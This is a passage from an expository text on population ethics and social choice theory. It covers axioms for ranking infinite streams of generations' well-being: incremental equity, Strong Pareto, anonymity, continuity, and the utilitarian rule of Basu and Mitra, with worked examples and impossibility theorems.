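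A fallback argument grants that we can compare levels. Eric Maskin proved in 1978 that, for three or more people, ranking by totals is still the only possibility if we combine anonymity and Strong Pareto with three further conditions:

- the levels of unaffected people do not matter;
- small changes in utility never cause a sudden jump in the ranking;
- stretching and shifting everyone's numbers in the same way makes no difference.

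Continuity, the condition about sudden jumps, excludes leximin. Robert Deschamps and Gevers showed that without it, and with a mild condition against favouring inequality, either leximin or a ranking that always puts the larger total first remains possible. The condition about stretching and shifting excludes the square-root rule. This condition can be challenged because it makes the zero of the scale arbitrary, whereas many writers use zero for a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. If zero has a meaning, a ranking could, for example, give each unit below it more weight than each unit above. Blackorby and colleagues describe such a rule.

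Measurement therefore supports invariance only under a condition that most people who discuss rich and poor generations do not accept. They can still adopt invariance as an ethical view, on which how much a gain matters depends on its size and not on the level it starts from. But that view is nearly incremental equity itself, so the derivation will do little to persuade someone who doubts the conclusion.

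### Generations of unequal size

So far each entry in a stream has stood for a generation of constant size. Suppose instead that one generation has 10 billion people and another has 1 billion, and that each entry is an average. Incremental equity then implies that giving one more unit to each of the 10 billion is exactly as good as giving one more unit to each of the 1 billion, so a person in the small generation counts ten times as much as a person in the large one. Taking a unit from every member of the large generation to give one to every member of the small generation would make the outcome neither better nor worse, although total utility would fall by 9 billion units.

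Finite anonymity between generations has the same defect. Suppose the large generation, with 10 billion people, has an average of 2 and the small one, with 1 billion, has an average of 5, and everyone within each generation is equally well off. If the averages swap, finite anonymity between generations implies that the outcome is equally good. Yet 10 billion people are now at 5, where only 1 billion were before. If we line up all 11 billion people from worst off to best off, 9 billion places in the line are higher than they were and none is lower. Strong Pareto and finite anonymity, applied to individual people, therefore imply that the swap is an improvement.

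We could let each entry be a generation's total utility. One unit then means the same amount of well-being wherever it goes, and incremental equity agrees with utilitarianism. But finite anonymity loses its motivation. The large generation has a total of 20 billion units and the small one has 5 billion. Swapping the totals would leave each person in the large generation with 0.5 units and each person in the small one with 20. Sidgwick's argument doesn't support this swap, because it does more than exchange the dates of two groups of people.

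The better remedy is to list people instead of generations. d'Aspremont points out that giving a generation a single number treats it as one person or a group of identical people. In his model, generation t contains a fixed number of people, nₜ, and each person has a separate entry. Strong Pareto and finite anonymity apply to these entries. The utilitarian rule makes one stream at least as good as another if some finite group of people, from any generations, has at least as much total well-being in the first stream and everyone outside the group is at least as well off there.

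Each generation's average now has a weight of nₜ, the number of people in it, so a unit for each of 10 billion people counts ten times as much as a unit for each of 1 billion. The weights depend on how many people a generation contains and not on when they live, so they don't discount later generations. If population sizes are fixed, invariance still holds for averages, because adding the same stream of averages to both sides leaves the weighted difference unchanged. Finite anonymity holds for individuals but not for averages.

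The individual model also ties fairness between generations to fairness within them. d'Aspremont shows that anyone who ranks by totals when only two people's interests conflict must also do so for any finite group. To compare (8, 3, 1) with (5, 5, 2), we can move one unit from the first person to the third, which turns the first list into the equally good (7, 3, 2). The third person now has the same utility in both lists, so we only need to compare (7, 3) with (5, 5), which have equal totals. A similar result holds for leximin. d'Aspremont concludes that whatever rule we adopt for people alive today, we must also apply to any finite group of later people. We could not, for example, give priority to the worst off within our own society and rank by totals across time. He grants that this may look very restrictive, since the first generation's values bind all later ones, but he also sees an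 advantage, because later generations that reason in the same way will agree with the plan.

The question is harder when a choice changes how many people there will be. Ramsey assumed a constant population and remarked only that a probable increase was a reason to save more. Sidgwick thought the population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as large as possible. On that view, 10 billion people with an average happiness of 5 (a total of 50 billion) are better than 8 billion with an average of 6 (a total of 48 billion).

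Kamaga (2017), in *Infinite-horizon critical-level leximin principles*, considers streams in which a generation's size can vary from one stream to another. His version of finite anonymity swaps entire generations, so each person keeps their own utility and the generations do not exchange averages. He also assumes that adding the same people to two streams that are identical from some generation onward does not change their ranking. From these conditions he proves that swapping the utility levels of any two individuals in different generations makes the stream neither better nor worse.

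Kamaga also uses a critical level, the utility at which an additional person makes a stream neither better nor worse. In the utilitarian version, each person contributes their utility minus the critical level. With a critical level of 0, having 10 billion people at 5 is better than having 8 billion at 6, as Sidgwick held. With a critical level of 2, the larger population contributes 30 billion and the smaller one 32 billion, so the smaller one is better. Incremental equity for individuals compares gains to people who exist in both streams, and is consistent with either critical level.

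## How incremental equity leads to the utilitarian rule

With a fixed number of people, the only ranking that satisfies both incremental equity and weak Pareto is the ranking by total utility. An infinite stream of utilities may have no total, so extending this result to infinite streams requires a rule that adds up only part of each stream. Basu and Mitra proposed such a rule in 2007 for generations of equal size.

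**The utilitarian rule.** Stream x is at least as good as stream y if there is some generation n such that

- the first n generations have at least as large a total in x as in y, and
- every generation after n is at least as well off in x as in y.

Lauwers describes this as a finite society making a judgement with which all later generations agree. The interests of generations 1 to n may conflict, and the rule settles the conflict by adding up their utilities. No generation after n does better in y, so there is no later conflict to settle.

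The rule ranks the options in the forest example, which the Suppes–Sen principle could not do. Over the first nine generations (n = 9), keeping the forest has the larger total, 2.25 against 2.2, and it gives every later generation 0.25 instead of 0, so it is better. In the full version of Lauwers's example, people can also wait longer before cutting, which lets the forest grow and more generations benefit. Suppose 100 generations wait at 0.1 and the next 100 live at 1, for a total of 110. Keeping the forest also gives a total of 110 by generation 440, and every generation after that gets more, so keeping it is still better. If people wait longer before cutting, the total from keeping the forest catches up later.

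Without the condition on later generations, the rule would violate Strong Pareto. It would require only that, for some n, one stream's total over the first n generations be at least as large as the other's. The streams (3, 3, 4, 3, 3, ...) and (3, 3, 3, 3, 3, ...) have the same total over the first two generations, so the rule would count them as equally good, although generation 3 is better off in the first stream and nobody is worse off.

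The freedom to choose n does not lead to contradictions. If both conditions hold at some n, they hold at every larger n, because the generations added to the total are all at least as well off in x. Suppose x passes the test against y at n = 10, and y passes it against x at n = 50. Then both pass at n = 50, so the first fifty generations have equal totals and every later generation has the same utility in both streams. The two streams are therefore equally good. The rule is also transitive, because if x passes against y at one n and y passes against z at another, x passes against z at the larger of the two.

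The rule compares generation 50 in one stream with generation 50 in the other. Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2022) point out in *Infinite Population Utilitarian Criteria* that this relies on a natural one-to-one match between the people in the two streams. Such a match exists if the same people live either way, but not if a choice changes how many are born. For that case they drop the matching and treat every rearrangement of a stream as equally good, which requires weakening Strong Pareto. Basu and Mitra's rule depends much less on the order of the generations. Any finite group of generations could replace the first n, so renumbering both streams in the same way never changes the result.

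### The least that the two axioms imply

Kamaga and Kojima proved the following.

**Theorem.** A social welfare relation satisfies Strong Pareto and incremental equity if and only if the utilitarian rule is a subrelation of it.

Anyone who accepts the two axioms must therefore accept every strict preference and every indifference of the rule. They need not accept anything more, because the rule itself satisfies both axioms. Kamaga and Kojima call it the minimum element among all the relations that satisfy them. Two people can accept both axioms and still disagree about a pair that the rule leaves unranked, such as (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...).

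Other theorems set an upper limit on which pairs of streams can be ranked. Goodman and Lederman characterize a utilitarian relation as the largest one that satisfies Strong Pareto, a condition they call quasi-independence, and the requirement that rearranging two streams in the same way never changes their ranking. Someone who accepts their axioms may therefore rank fewer pairs than that relation does but not more, whereas Kamaga and Kojima's axioms require at least the rankings given by the utilitarian rule.

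One half of Kamaga and Kojima's theorem is quick to prove: any relation that keeps all the utilitarian rule's rankings, including ties, satisfies Strong Pareto and incremental equity. If x is better than y for generation 7 and worse for nobody, then the first seven generations have a larger total in x and no later generation loses. The rule therefore ranks x above y, and so does the relation, as Strong Pareto requires. If x and y differ only by a transfer between generations 2 and 7, then the first seven generations have equal totals and later generations are unaffected. The rule therefore ranks the streams as equally good, and so does the relation, as incremental equity requires.

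### The proof from two axioms

The other half shows that the axioms force the rule's verdicts on any relation that satisfies them. Take these two streams:

- x = (5, 1, 4, 3, 3, ...)
- y = (2, 6, 1, 3, 3, ...)

The first three generations total 10 in x and 9 in y, and the streams are identical from generation 4 onwards, so the utilitarian rule ranks x above y. Strong Pareto and finite anonymity alone do not determine how x and y rank, because the first three entries, sorted from lowest to highest, are 1, 4, 5 in x and 1, 2, 6 in y, so x is higher in the second place and y is higher in the third.

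**Step 1: streams with equal totals are equally good.** The first three generations have one more unit in x than in y. Let z be the stream y with that extra unit given to generation 1, so z = (3, 6, 1, 3, 3, ...). We can now turn x into z by transfers in which generation 3 is always one of the two partners:

1. Generation 1 has 5 and should have 3, so it gives two units to generation 3. The stream becomes (3, 1, 6, 3, 3, ...).
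2. Generation 2 has 1 and should have 6, so it receives five units from generation 3. The stream becomes (3, 6, 1, 3, 3, ...), which is z.

By incremental equity, neither transfer makes the stream better or worse, and by transitivity x is exactly as good as z.

**Step 2. The stream with the larger total is better.** Generation 1 has 3 in z and 2 in y, and every other generation has the same in both, so z is better than y by Strong Pareto. Since x is as good as z, x is better than y.

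The same procedure works for any n. For each of the first n − 1 generations, one transfer to or from generation n removes the difference. Because the totals match, generation n then also has the right amount, so the procedure takes at most n − 1 transfers.

Two streams may also differ after generation n. Suppose x is (5, 1, 3, 4, 4, 4, ...) and y is (2, 6, 1, 3, 3, 3, ...). The first three generations total 9 in both streams, but every later generation is one unit better off in x. Kamaga and Kojima extend the stretch until the total in x is strictly larger. Here that means including generation 4, which makes the totals 13 and 12. The intermediate stream z takes its first four entries from y, with the extra unit given to generation 1, and the rest from x, so z = (3, 6, 1, 3, 4, 4, ...). Transfers among the first four generations turn x into z. By Strong Pareto, z is better than y, because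 generation 1 and everyone from generation 5 onwards do better in it. For generations 5 onwards, the proof uses only Strong Pareto.

Kamaga and Kojima allow utilities to be any real numbers. On a scale from 0 to 10, always using the last generation as a partner can fail. To turn (10, 0, 10) into (5, 10, 5), generation 1 would first give five units to generation 3, raising it to 15. Moving utility directly from generations above their target to generations below it avoids this. Generation 1 gives five units to generation 2, then generation 3 does the same, and every utility stays between 0 and 10. If the surplus in step 2 would push generation 1 above 10, several generations can share it.

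A coarse scale makes more difference when a generation can only be at 0 or 1, as in a result that Lauwers proved about complete rankings. The only possible transfer then takes a unit from a generation at 1 and gives it to a generation at 0, which is the same as swapping their levels. So incremental equity adds nothing to finite anonymity, and the utilitarian rule coincides with the Suppes–Sen principle. The two can differ only when there are at least three levels, as when we compare (0, 2) with (1, 1).

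### Basu and Mitra's own axioms

Basu and Mitra characterized the same rule without incremental equity. They used Strong Pareto, finite anonymity and invariance. Invariance means that if two streams differ in only finitely many generations, adding the same stream to both does not change their ranking. A relation satisfies these three axioms if and only if the utilitarian rule is a subrelation of it.

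Their axioms also imply that x and z are equally good, but the proof relies on a different kind of step, the subtracting and sorting used earlier to show that (8, 3, 1) and (5, 5, 2) are equally good.

In this proof, invariance permits the subtractions and finite anonymity permits the sorting. We change the numbers until two descriptions match, and the proof is convincing only if those changes preserve everything that matters. Each step in Kamaga and Kojima's proof is instead a transfer one can picture, in which one generation loses two units and another gains them.

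Given Strong Pareto, incremental equity is equivalent to Basu and Mitra's finite anonymity and invariance axioms together, so each theorem follows from the other. Separating the two axioms makes it easier to see why discounting and leximin conflict with incremental equity, because discounting violates only finite anonymity and leximin violates only invariance.

### Does the axiom assume its conclusion?

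Critics of utilitarianism mostly object to its indifference about who gets what. Incremental equity requires that indifference between two generations, and a short calculation extends it to any finite number. After their proof for finite populations, Blackorby and colleagues write that transfers are neutral, so all distributions of the same total are equally good "and Utilitarianism results". It is fair to ask whether such a proof gives anyone a reason to become a utilitarian.

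Every valid argument's conclusion is contained in its premises, so this alone is no objection to deriving the utilitarian rule from incremental equity. A more useful test is whether someone could have grounds for accepting incremental equity before accepting the rule. The axiom is logically much weaker than the rule, since it does not even imply that more is better. That follows from Strong Pareto, which is also the only axiom used to compare the infinite tail of generations.

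But hardly anyone in this dispute objects to Strong Pareto. Leximin satisfies it, and so does the generalized Lorenz criterion. The latter compares the worst-off generation, then the combined total of the two worst off, then of the three worst off, and so on, and ranks one stream above another only if it is never behind. These rivals disagree with utilitarianism only about what to do when one generation gains and another loses, and incremental equity stipulates the utilitarian answer to that case. So the proof does beg the question against an egalitarian.

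Kamaga and Kojima offered incremental equity as a way to compare rankings. Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura had already shown which rankings result from adding Pigou–Dalton equity or Hammond equity to Strong Pareto and finite anonymity. (Hammond equity favours narrowing a gap between two generations even if the better-off one loses more than the other gains.) Adding incremental equity instead gives the utilitarian ranking, so each of the three rankings has an axiom of the same form. The table applies all three to conflicts between two generations, with every later generation at 3.

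| Axiom added to Strong Pareto and finite anonymity | Least ranking that results | (5, 5) against (1, 9) | (4, 4) against (1, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigou–Dalton equity | Generalized Lorenz | (5, 5) is better | Unranked |
| Hammond equity | Leximin | (5, 5) is better | (4, 4) is better |
| Incremental equity | Utilitarian | Equally good | (1, 9) is better |

No ranking can satisfy incremental equity together with either of the other two, because it ranks (5, 5) and (1, 9) differently from them. The axiom's closeness to the utilitarian rule is an advantage here, because the axiom states in one line a claim about two generations that a utilitarian has to accept and a supporter of leximin has to deny.

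A defender can make a stronger case for the axiom, because most people can form a view about a transfer between two generations, whereas nobody can survey a ranking of all endless streams and decide whether to accept it. Lauwers quotes the economist William Thomson, for whom the aim of axiomatic work is to describe in detail what various properties imply, alone or in combination. On this view, the theorem is useful because it extends a judgement about a simple case to cases where people have no judgement.

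Lauwers gives an example of such a case, though he uses it to compare rules, not to defend an axiom. In plan A, the first 3,001 generations live at 0.3 and everyone after them at 0.5. In plan B, the first 2,000 live at 0.2 and everyone after them at 0.5. Under B, the first 2,000 generations lose 0.1 each, or 200 units in total, and the next 1,001 gain 0.2 each, or 200.2 units in total. The utilitarian rule ranks B above A by 0.2, one generation's gain, while leximin ranks A above B. Few people would know how to rank these plans by looking at them, but someone who is sure that transfers between two generations are neutral can work out an answer without having assumed it.

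The simplicity of the case also makes it easy to reject. Shown (5, 5) and (1, 9), many people immediately prefer (5, 5). Some of them may be thinking of money instead of well-being, but people often keep the preference when corrected. Sidgwick, a utilitarian, would have shared it. So the axiom's clarity helps only with people who already agree with it about two generations, or who have no view yet and come to agree on reflection. Basu and Mitra's version is no more persuasive to egalitarians, because it moves the disputed claim into invariance, which is harder to picture.

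The theorem can also be useful to someone who rejects its consequences. Lauwers treats axioms as open to revision when they lead to consequences we cannot accept, and he cites the economists Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal in support. A person who is convinced that plan A is better than plan B can go back through the proof to find the step they disagree with. The proof turns A into B through 2,000 transfers of 0.1, each from one of the first 2,000 generations to one of the next 1,000, and then raises generation 3,001 from 0.3 to 0.5. The last change harms nobody, so anyone who still prefers plan A has to say that at least one of the transfers makes things worse. The first transfer, for example, takes two generations at 0.3 and leaves one at 0.2 and the other at 0.4.

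## Why benefits cannot be moved infinitely many times

The proof that turns plan A into plan B uses 2,000 transfers. Incremental equity applies to any finite number of transfers, but treating an infinite series of them as neutral can contradict Strong Pareto.

### Passing a unit on for ever

Suppose generation 1 has one unit of utility and nobody else has any. It gives the unit to generation 2, which gives it to generation 3, and so on:

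- (1, 0, 0, 0, ...)
- (0, 1, 0, 0, ...)
- (0, 0, 1, 0, ...)

By incremental equity, every stream in this list is as good as the first. Generation 50 has the unit in the fiftieth stream and nothing in any later one. The same is true of every other generation at its own place in the list, so the streams approach (0, 0, 0, ...) generation by generation. Strong Pareto ranks (0, 0, 0, ...) below the first stream, (1, 0, 0, ...).

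No single step eliminates the unit of benefit. After any finite number of steps, some generation still has it, so the steps never produce the stream in which no generation has it.

Debates about saving contain a similar puzzle. If the unit grows while people wait, the streams might be (1, 0, 0, ...), (0, 2, 0, ...), (0, 0, 3, ...). Each postponement is now an improvement, yet people who always postpone never consume anything. Some defenders of discounting infer that we must give later generations less weight. Rendall (2018), in *Discounting and the Paradox of the Indefinitely Postponed Splurge*, replies that utilitarians who do not discount could never get trapped in endless saving. The example partly supports him, because waiting forever is itself a plan and, under equal weights, it is worse than every plan that ends in consumption. But no stopping date is best under equal weights, because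 a later date is always better.

### Handing a unit back

Suppose every generation in the stream (1, 1, 1, ...) except the first gives one unit to the generation before it, all at once. Generation 2 gives a unit to generation 1 and receives one from generation 3, so it still has one unit, and the same is true of every later generation. Generation 1 receives a unit and gives none, so the result is (2, 1, 1, 1, ...). Strong Pareto ranks this stream above the original, although each transfer only moved a unit from one generation to another.

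If only the first three of these transfers take place, generation 4 gives up a unit and gets none back. The stream is then (2, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, ...), which is exactly as good as the original under incremental equity. A fourth transfer gives generation 4 its unit back but leaves generation 5 a unit short. A finite chain of transfers always leaves some generation short, but an endless chain leaves none short.

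It doesn't help to let each generation take part in only one transfer at a time, because two rounds produce the same result:

1. Generation 3 gives a unit to generation 2, generation 5 to generation 4, generation 7 to generation 6, and so on. The stream becomes (1, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...).
2. Generation 2 gives a unit to generation 1, generation 4 to generation 3, generation 6 to generation 5, and so on. The stream becomes (2, 1, 1, 1, ...).

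Someone who accepts Strong Pareto can count one of these rounds as neutral, but not both. A similar choice arises with infinite rearrangements of levels, and the extended utilitarian rule has to settle it.

### Splitting a unit into smaller and smaller shares

We can also keep the unit among the early generations and divide it ever more finely:

- (1, 0, 0, 0, ...)
- (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0, ...)
- (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, ...)

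To divide the unit among n generations, generation 1 gives 1/n to each of the next n − 1. The resulting stream is therefore exactly as good as (1, 0, 0, ...). Its total is always 1, but its largest entry shrinks towards zero as n grows.

Most papers measure the distance between two streams by the largest difference between them in any one generation. By this measure, the stream with a hundred shares of 0.01 is 0.01 away from (0, 0, 0, ...). A ranking is continuous if, whenever every stream in a sequence approaching a limit is at least as good as some fixed stream, the limit is too, and the same holds for "at most as good".

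**Continuity in the largest difference** applies to any sequence of streams whose largest difference from a stream x shrinks to zero. If every stream in the sequence is at least as good as y, then so is x. If y is at least as good as every stream in the sequence, then y is at least as good as x.

**Theorem.** No social welfare relation satisfies Strong Pareto, incremental equity and continuity in the largest difference.

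1. Let sₙ be the stream in which the first n generations have 1/n each and everyone else has 0. By incremental equity, sₙ is exactly as good as (1, 0, 0, ...).
2. The largest difference between sₙ and (0, 0, 0, ...) is 1/n, so these streams approach (0, 0, 0, ...) as n grows.
3. Each sₙ is at least as good as (1, 0, 0, ...). By continuity, (0, 0, 0, ...) is also at least as good as (1, 0, 0, ...).
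4. By Strong Pareto, (1, 0, 0, ...) is better than (0, 0, 0, ...), so (0, 0, 0, ...) is not at least as good. This contradicts step 3.

Every comparison in the proof follows from the axioms, so the conflict arises even if the relation leaves some pairs of streams unranked.

Weakening the Pareto condition does not avoid the problem either. In the stream (1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...), every generation has something, so even weak Pareto ranks it above (0, 0, 0, ...). Under incremental equity, replacing the first n entries with their average gives an equally good stream. That average is about 0.2 for ten generations and 0.02 for a hundred, so the averaged streams again approach (0, 0, 0, ...). Hara, Shinotsuka and colleagues (2006), in *On the Possibility of Continuous, Paretian and Egalitarian Evaluation of Infinite Utility*, use this averaging to prove that no ranking combines weak Pareto, a one-sided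 form of continuity, and the condition that averaging never makes a stream worse. They were interested in rankings that favour equality, but the result also applies to rankings that are indifferent to averaging, because these meet the condition too.

### Diamond's theorem

The best-known conflict of this kind is older and uses finite anonymity instead of incremental equity. In *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, Diamond (1965) studied two senses in which streams can approach a limit, generation by generation and in the largest difference. He proved that no complete ranking satisfies Strong Pareto, finite anonymity and continuity in the largest difference. Lauwers notes that Diamond credited this result to the economist Menahem Yaari.

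Diamond stated the theorem for complete rankings, but it holds for incomplete ones too, and Estevan, Maura and Valero (2024), in *Intergenerational Preferences and Continuity*, state it for both. A simplified version of a stream from their paper shows why. Put generation 1 at 0 and arrange the later generations in groups, so that the nth group has the levels 1/n, 2/n, and so on up to 1:

x = (0, 1, 1/2, 1, 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1/4, ...)

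In the group of four, the levels are 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. We can give the 1 to generation 1, give generation 1's 0 to the first member of the group, and move the other three levels along by one place, so that the group has 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. This only rearranges five levels, so by finite anonymity the new stream is as good as x. But generation 1 has gained a whole unit, while the four generations in the group have lost a quarter each.

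In the group of a thousand, the same rearrangement takes 0.001 from each of a thousand generations. As the groups grow, the rearranged streams approach one in which generation 1 has gained a unit and nobody has lost anything. Continuity implies that x is at least as good as that stream, but Strong Pareto implies that x is worse.

Since incremental equity implies finite anonymity, this argument also excludes incremental equity. The proof with equal shares shows that incremental equity leads to a conflict much sooner, because it can split a unit whatever levels people are at, whereas finite anonymity needs an existing ladder of closely spaced levels. Suppose we consider only streams in which finitely many generations have positive utility and the rest have 0. We can rank these by sorting the utilities from highest to lowest and adding half of the highest, a quarter of the next, an eighth of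 the next, and so on. This ranking satisfies Strong Pareto, finite anonymity and continuity. It scores (1, 0, 0, ...) at 0.5 and (1/2, 1/2, 0, ...) at 0.375, and n equal shares always score less than 1/n. Few people would defend a rule that gives most weight to the best off, but it shows that impartiality between generations can coexist with continuity on these streams. Incremental equity cannot, because a single unit is enough to produce the contradiction.

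### Which assumption to give up

The theorem is not a reason to prefer incremental equity's egalitarian rivals, because they are no better off. Hara and colleagues prove a similar conflict for Pigou–Dalton equity. In the stream (1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...), generation 1 can give a third of a unit to generation 3, which lowers the largest entry to 2/3. Repeating the procedure, with more than one transfer per round where necessary, cuts the largest entry by a third each time, so that after ten rounds it is below 0.02. Pigou–Dalton equity counts every transfer as an improvement, yet the streams approach (0, 0, 0, ...), which is worse than the original stream.

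In *Equity, continuity, and myopia*, Shinotsuka uses a different notion of closeness, the Mackey topology. He finds that the only strict ranking that is both equitable and continuous is the trivial one, in which no stream is better than any other.

Discounting satisfies continuity. If each generation counts 1 per cent less than the one before, a unit split equally among the first thousand generations is worth a tenth as much as a whole unit for generation 1, and its value approaches zero as it is split among more generations. Continuity is one of the five postulates from which Koopmans derived discounted utilitarianism. He admitted an ethical preference for treating generations neutrally, but gave it up because it conflicted with postulates he thought reasonable.

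So the choice is largely between continuity and impartiality. Most writers who keep Strong Pareto and equal treatment, including Kamaga and Kojima, impose no continuity condition.

The reason Lauwers gives is that strong Pareto and finite anonymity express ethical ideas, while continuity is a technical condition whose content depends on how we measure distance. He calls continuity "manipulable". The table shows how far two streams are from (0, 0, 0, ...) under five measures.

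| Measure of distance | A whole unit for generation 100 | 0.01 for each of the first 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Largest difference | 1 | 0.01 |
| Sum of differences, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... | Almost 0 | About 0.01 |
| Square root of the sum of squared differences | 1 | 0.1 |
| Sum of differences | 1 | 1 |
| 1 whenever the streams differ at all | 1 | 1 |

The weights in the second row already discount the future, so an impartial evaluator has no reason to accept that kind of continuity. Under the measure in the last row, no sequence of streams approaches another without eventually equalling it, so every ranking is continuous. Kuntal Banerjee and Tapan Mitra found a test that covers the first four measures. As Estevan and colleagues report it, a ranking that satisfies Strong Pareto and finite anonymity can be continuous, even in a one-sided sense, only if (0, 0, 0, ...) keeps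 some minimum distance from all the streams with a total of 1. The first three measures fail this test because a total of 1, split equally among enough generations, comes arbitrarily close to (0, 0, 0, ...). The sum of differences passes it.

Estevan and colleagues go further and choose the notion of closeness to suit the ranking. They prove that any ranking is continuous under a sufficiently fine notion of closeness, and they describe how to construct one. This reconciles the axioms mathematically, but it makes continuity useless as a test, because even a ranking that someone finds absurd would pass.

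### What a jump in the ranking costs

Koopmans wanted continuity because a small change in a prospect should not drastically change its place in the ranking. Continuity is also useful because, together with the Pareto condition, it lets us represent a complete ranking by a numerical function, to which economists can apply stronger mathematical methods.

His worry can be stated without an arbitrary measure of distance, using a condition from Hara and colleagues: if one stream is better than another, it should remain better when every generation in the worse stream gains the same, sufficiently small, amount. Incremental equity and Strong Pareto together violate this condition. They rank (1, 0, 0, ...) above (0, 0, 0, ...) but below (0.001, 0.001, 0.001, ...), because giving 0.001 to each of a thousand generations is as good as giving 1 to the first, and all later generations gain too. The same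 holds for a millionth or a billionth. Any equal gain for every generation in the worse stream, however small, therefore reverses the ranking, and nobody can estimate the well-being of distant generations that precisely.

A utilitarian can answer that a billionth for each of infinitely many generations is not a small change. With a thousand generations, the ranking by totals switches when each has 0.001, and with a million it switches when each has a millionth. The ranking is continuous in both cases, but the switching point moves towards zero as the number of generations grows, and reaches zero in an endless future. This explains the jump as a result of counting everyone equally over an endless future, but the verdicts remain just as sensitive to tiny errors. It also does not settle the objection about sacrifice, that such small gains should not outweigh a large loss.

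Measuring the distance between streams by the sum of differences offers a partial compromise, because a small change for infinitely many generations then counts as large. One ranking that is continuous under this measure puts x at least as high as y when the losses in moving from y to x have a finite total and the gains are at least as large. It satisfies Strong Pareto and incremental equity, and it treats some endless series of transfers as neutral. Suppose generation 1 has one unit, keeps half and passes on the rest, and each later generation does the same with what it receives. The result is (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...). Under this ranking, it is exactly as good as (1, 0, 0, ...), although the utilitarian rule leaves the two unranked. The amount passed on shrinks towards zero, and after ten transfers it is less than a thousandth of the unit. It would never shrink if each generation passed on the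 whole unit.

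## The extended utilitarian rule

The utilitarian rule leaves (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) unranked. However large we make n, infinitely many later generations do better in one stream and infinitely many do better in the other. Yet the streams seem equally good. In both, one generation in each pair (1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on) gets a unit, and the streams differ only in which one. Lauwers thinks a preference for (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) reveals a form of impatience, since that stream's only advantage is that every unit arrives one generation sooner.

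Finite anonymity does not cover this pair. To rank the two streams as equally good, we need an anonymity axiom that also covers some infinite rearrangements, and we have to decide which ones.

### Indifference to every rearrangement

The simplest answer is to allow all of them.

**Strong anonymity.** Every rearrangement of a stream is as good as the original, even if it moves infinitely many generations.

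Strong anonymity conflicts with Strong Pareto, as an example from Lauwers shows. Divide the future into blocks of a hundred generations. In the first stream, the first 99 generations of every block are at 1 and the last is at 0. In the second, the first generation of every block is at 1 and the other 99 are at 0. Both streams contain infinitely many 1s and 0s, so we can match the 1s in one with the 1s in the other, and the 0s with the 0s. Each stream is therefore a rearrangement of the other, and strong anonymity makes them equally good. But 98 generations in every block do better in the first stream and nobody does worse, so Strong Pareto makes the first stream better.

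The rearrangement in this example changes the share of generations that live well. The same trouble arises without such a change in a stream found by the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel, in which no two generations have the same level. Generation t has 2 − 1/t if t is even and 1/t if t is odd. The table lists the odd generations in reverse order, followed by the even ones, so that the levels rise from left to right.

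| Generation | ... | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original level | ... | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 3/2 | 7/4 | 11/6 | ... |
| Level after the rearrangement | ... | 1/3 | 1 | 3/2 | 7/4 | 11/6 | 15/8 | ... |

Each generation gets the level of the one to its right. Every level still occurs exactly once, but every generation is better off. Strong anonymity therefore conflicts even with weak Pareto.

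Keeping strong anonymity requires weakening the Pareto condition, as Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber do. One simple rule of this kind ranks streams by the highest level that no generation falls below. It makes (1, 1/2, 1/3, ...) and (0, 0, 0, ...) equally good, although every generation is better off in the first. The extended utilitarian rule instead keeps Strong Pareto and restricts which rearrangements of generations must leave a stream equally good.

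### Rearrangements that close up

In Fleurbaey and Michel's example, generation 1 takes the level of generation 2, generation 2 that of generation 4, generation 4 that of generation 6, and so on. The chain never returns to generation 1. A cyclic permutation is a rearrangement in which every such chain returns to its starting point after finitely many steps. Swapping generation 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on is cyclic, because each chain returns after two steps. These chains can have any finite length, and a single permutation can contain ever longer ones.

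Cyclic permutations never conflict with Strong Pareto. Each loop only rearranges levels within a finite set of generations, so its total stays the same and no generation in it can gain unless another loses. Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams*, proved that every other permutation conflicts with Strong Pareto, even if generations can only be at 0 or 1. In the table's chain, if the even generations are at 1 and the odd ones at 0, the rearrangement turns (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) into (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), so generation 1 gains a unit and no generation loses.

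However, we cannot accept every cyclic permutation at once. Indifference is transitive, so a ranking that is indifferent to two permutations must also be indifferent to performing one after the other, and the combination may not be cyclic. Demichelis, Mitra and Sorger (2010), in *Intergenerational equity and stationarity*, give an example with two sets of swaps. Starting from (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...):

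1. Swap generations 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and so on. The stream becomes (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...).
2. Leave generation 1 alone and swap 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 6 and 7, and so on. The stream becomes (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...).

Again generation 1 gains a unit and no other generation loses. Strong Pareto counts this as an improvement, so someone who accepts it can treat either step as neutral for every stream, but not both. The same was true of the two rounds of transfers that turned (1, 1, 1, ...) into (2, 1, 1, ...).

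The permutations we accept must therefore form a group. This means that performing any two of them in succession gives another member of the set, and so does undoing any one of them. Basu and Mitra, in *On the Existence of Paretian Social Welfare Relations for Infinite Utility Streams*, showed that Strong Pareto demands nothing more:

- If a social welfare relation satisfies Strong Pareto, then the permutations to which it is always indifferent are all cyclic and form a group.
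- For every group of cyclic permutations, some social welfare relation satisfies Strong Pareto and is always indifferent to exactly the permutations in that group.

To prove the second part, they enlarge the Suppes–Sen principle. One stream is at least as good as another if some permutation in the group rearranges it so that every generation gets at least as much as it does in the other stream.

Relaxing transitivity would not allow the excluded permutations. Adachi, Cato and Kamaga (2014), in *Extended anonymity and Paretian relations on infinite utility streams*, examined three weaker consistency conditions and found that they loosen only the group requirement, so the permutations must still be cyclic.

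These results lead to the following axiom.

Let Q be a group of cyclic permutations that includes all rearrangements of finitely many generations. Under **Q-anonymity**, rearranging a stream by any permutation in Q leaves it equally good.

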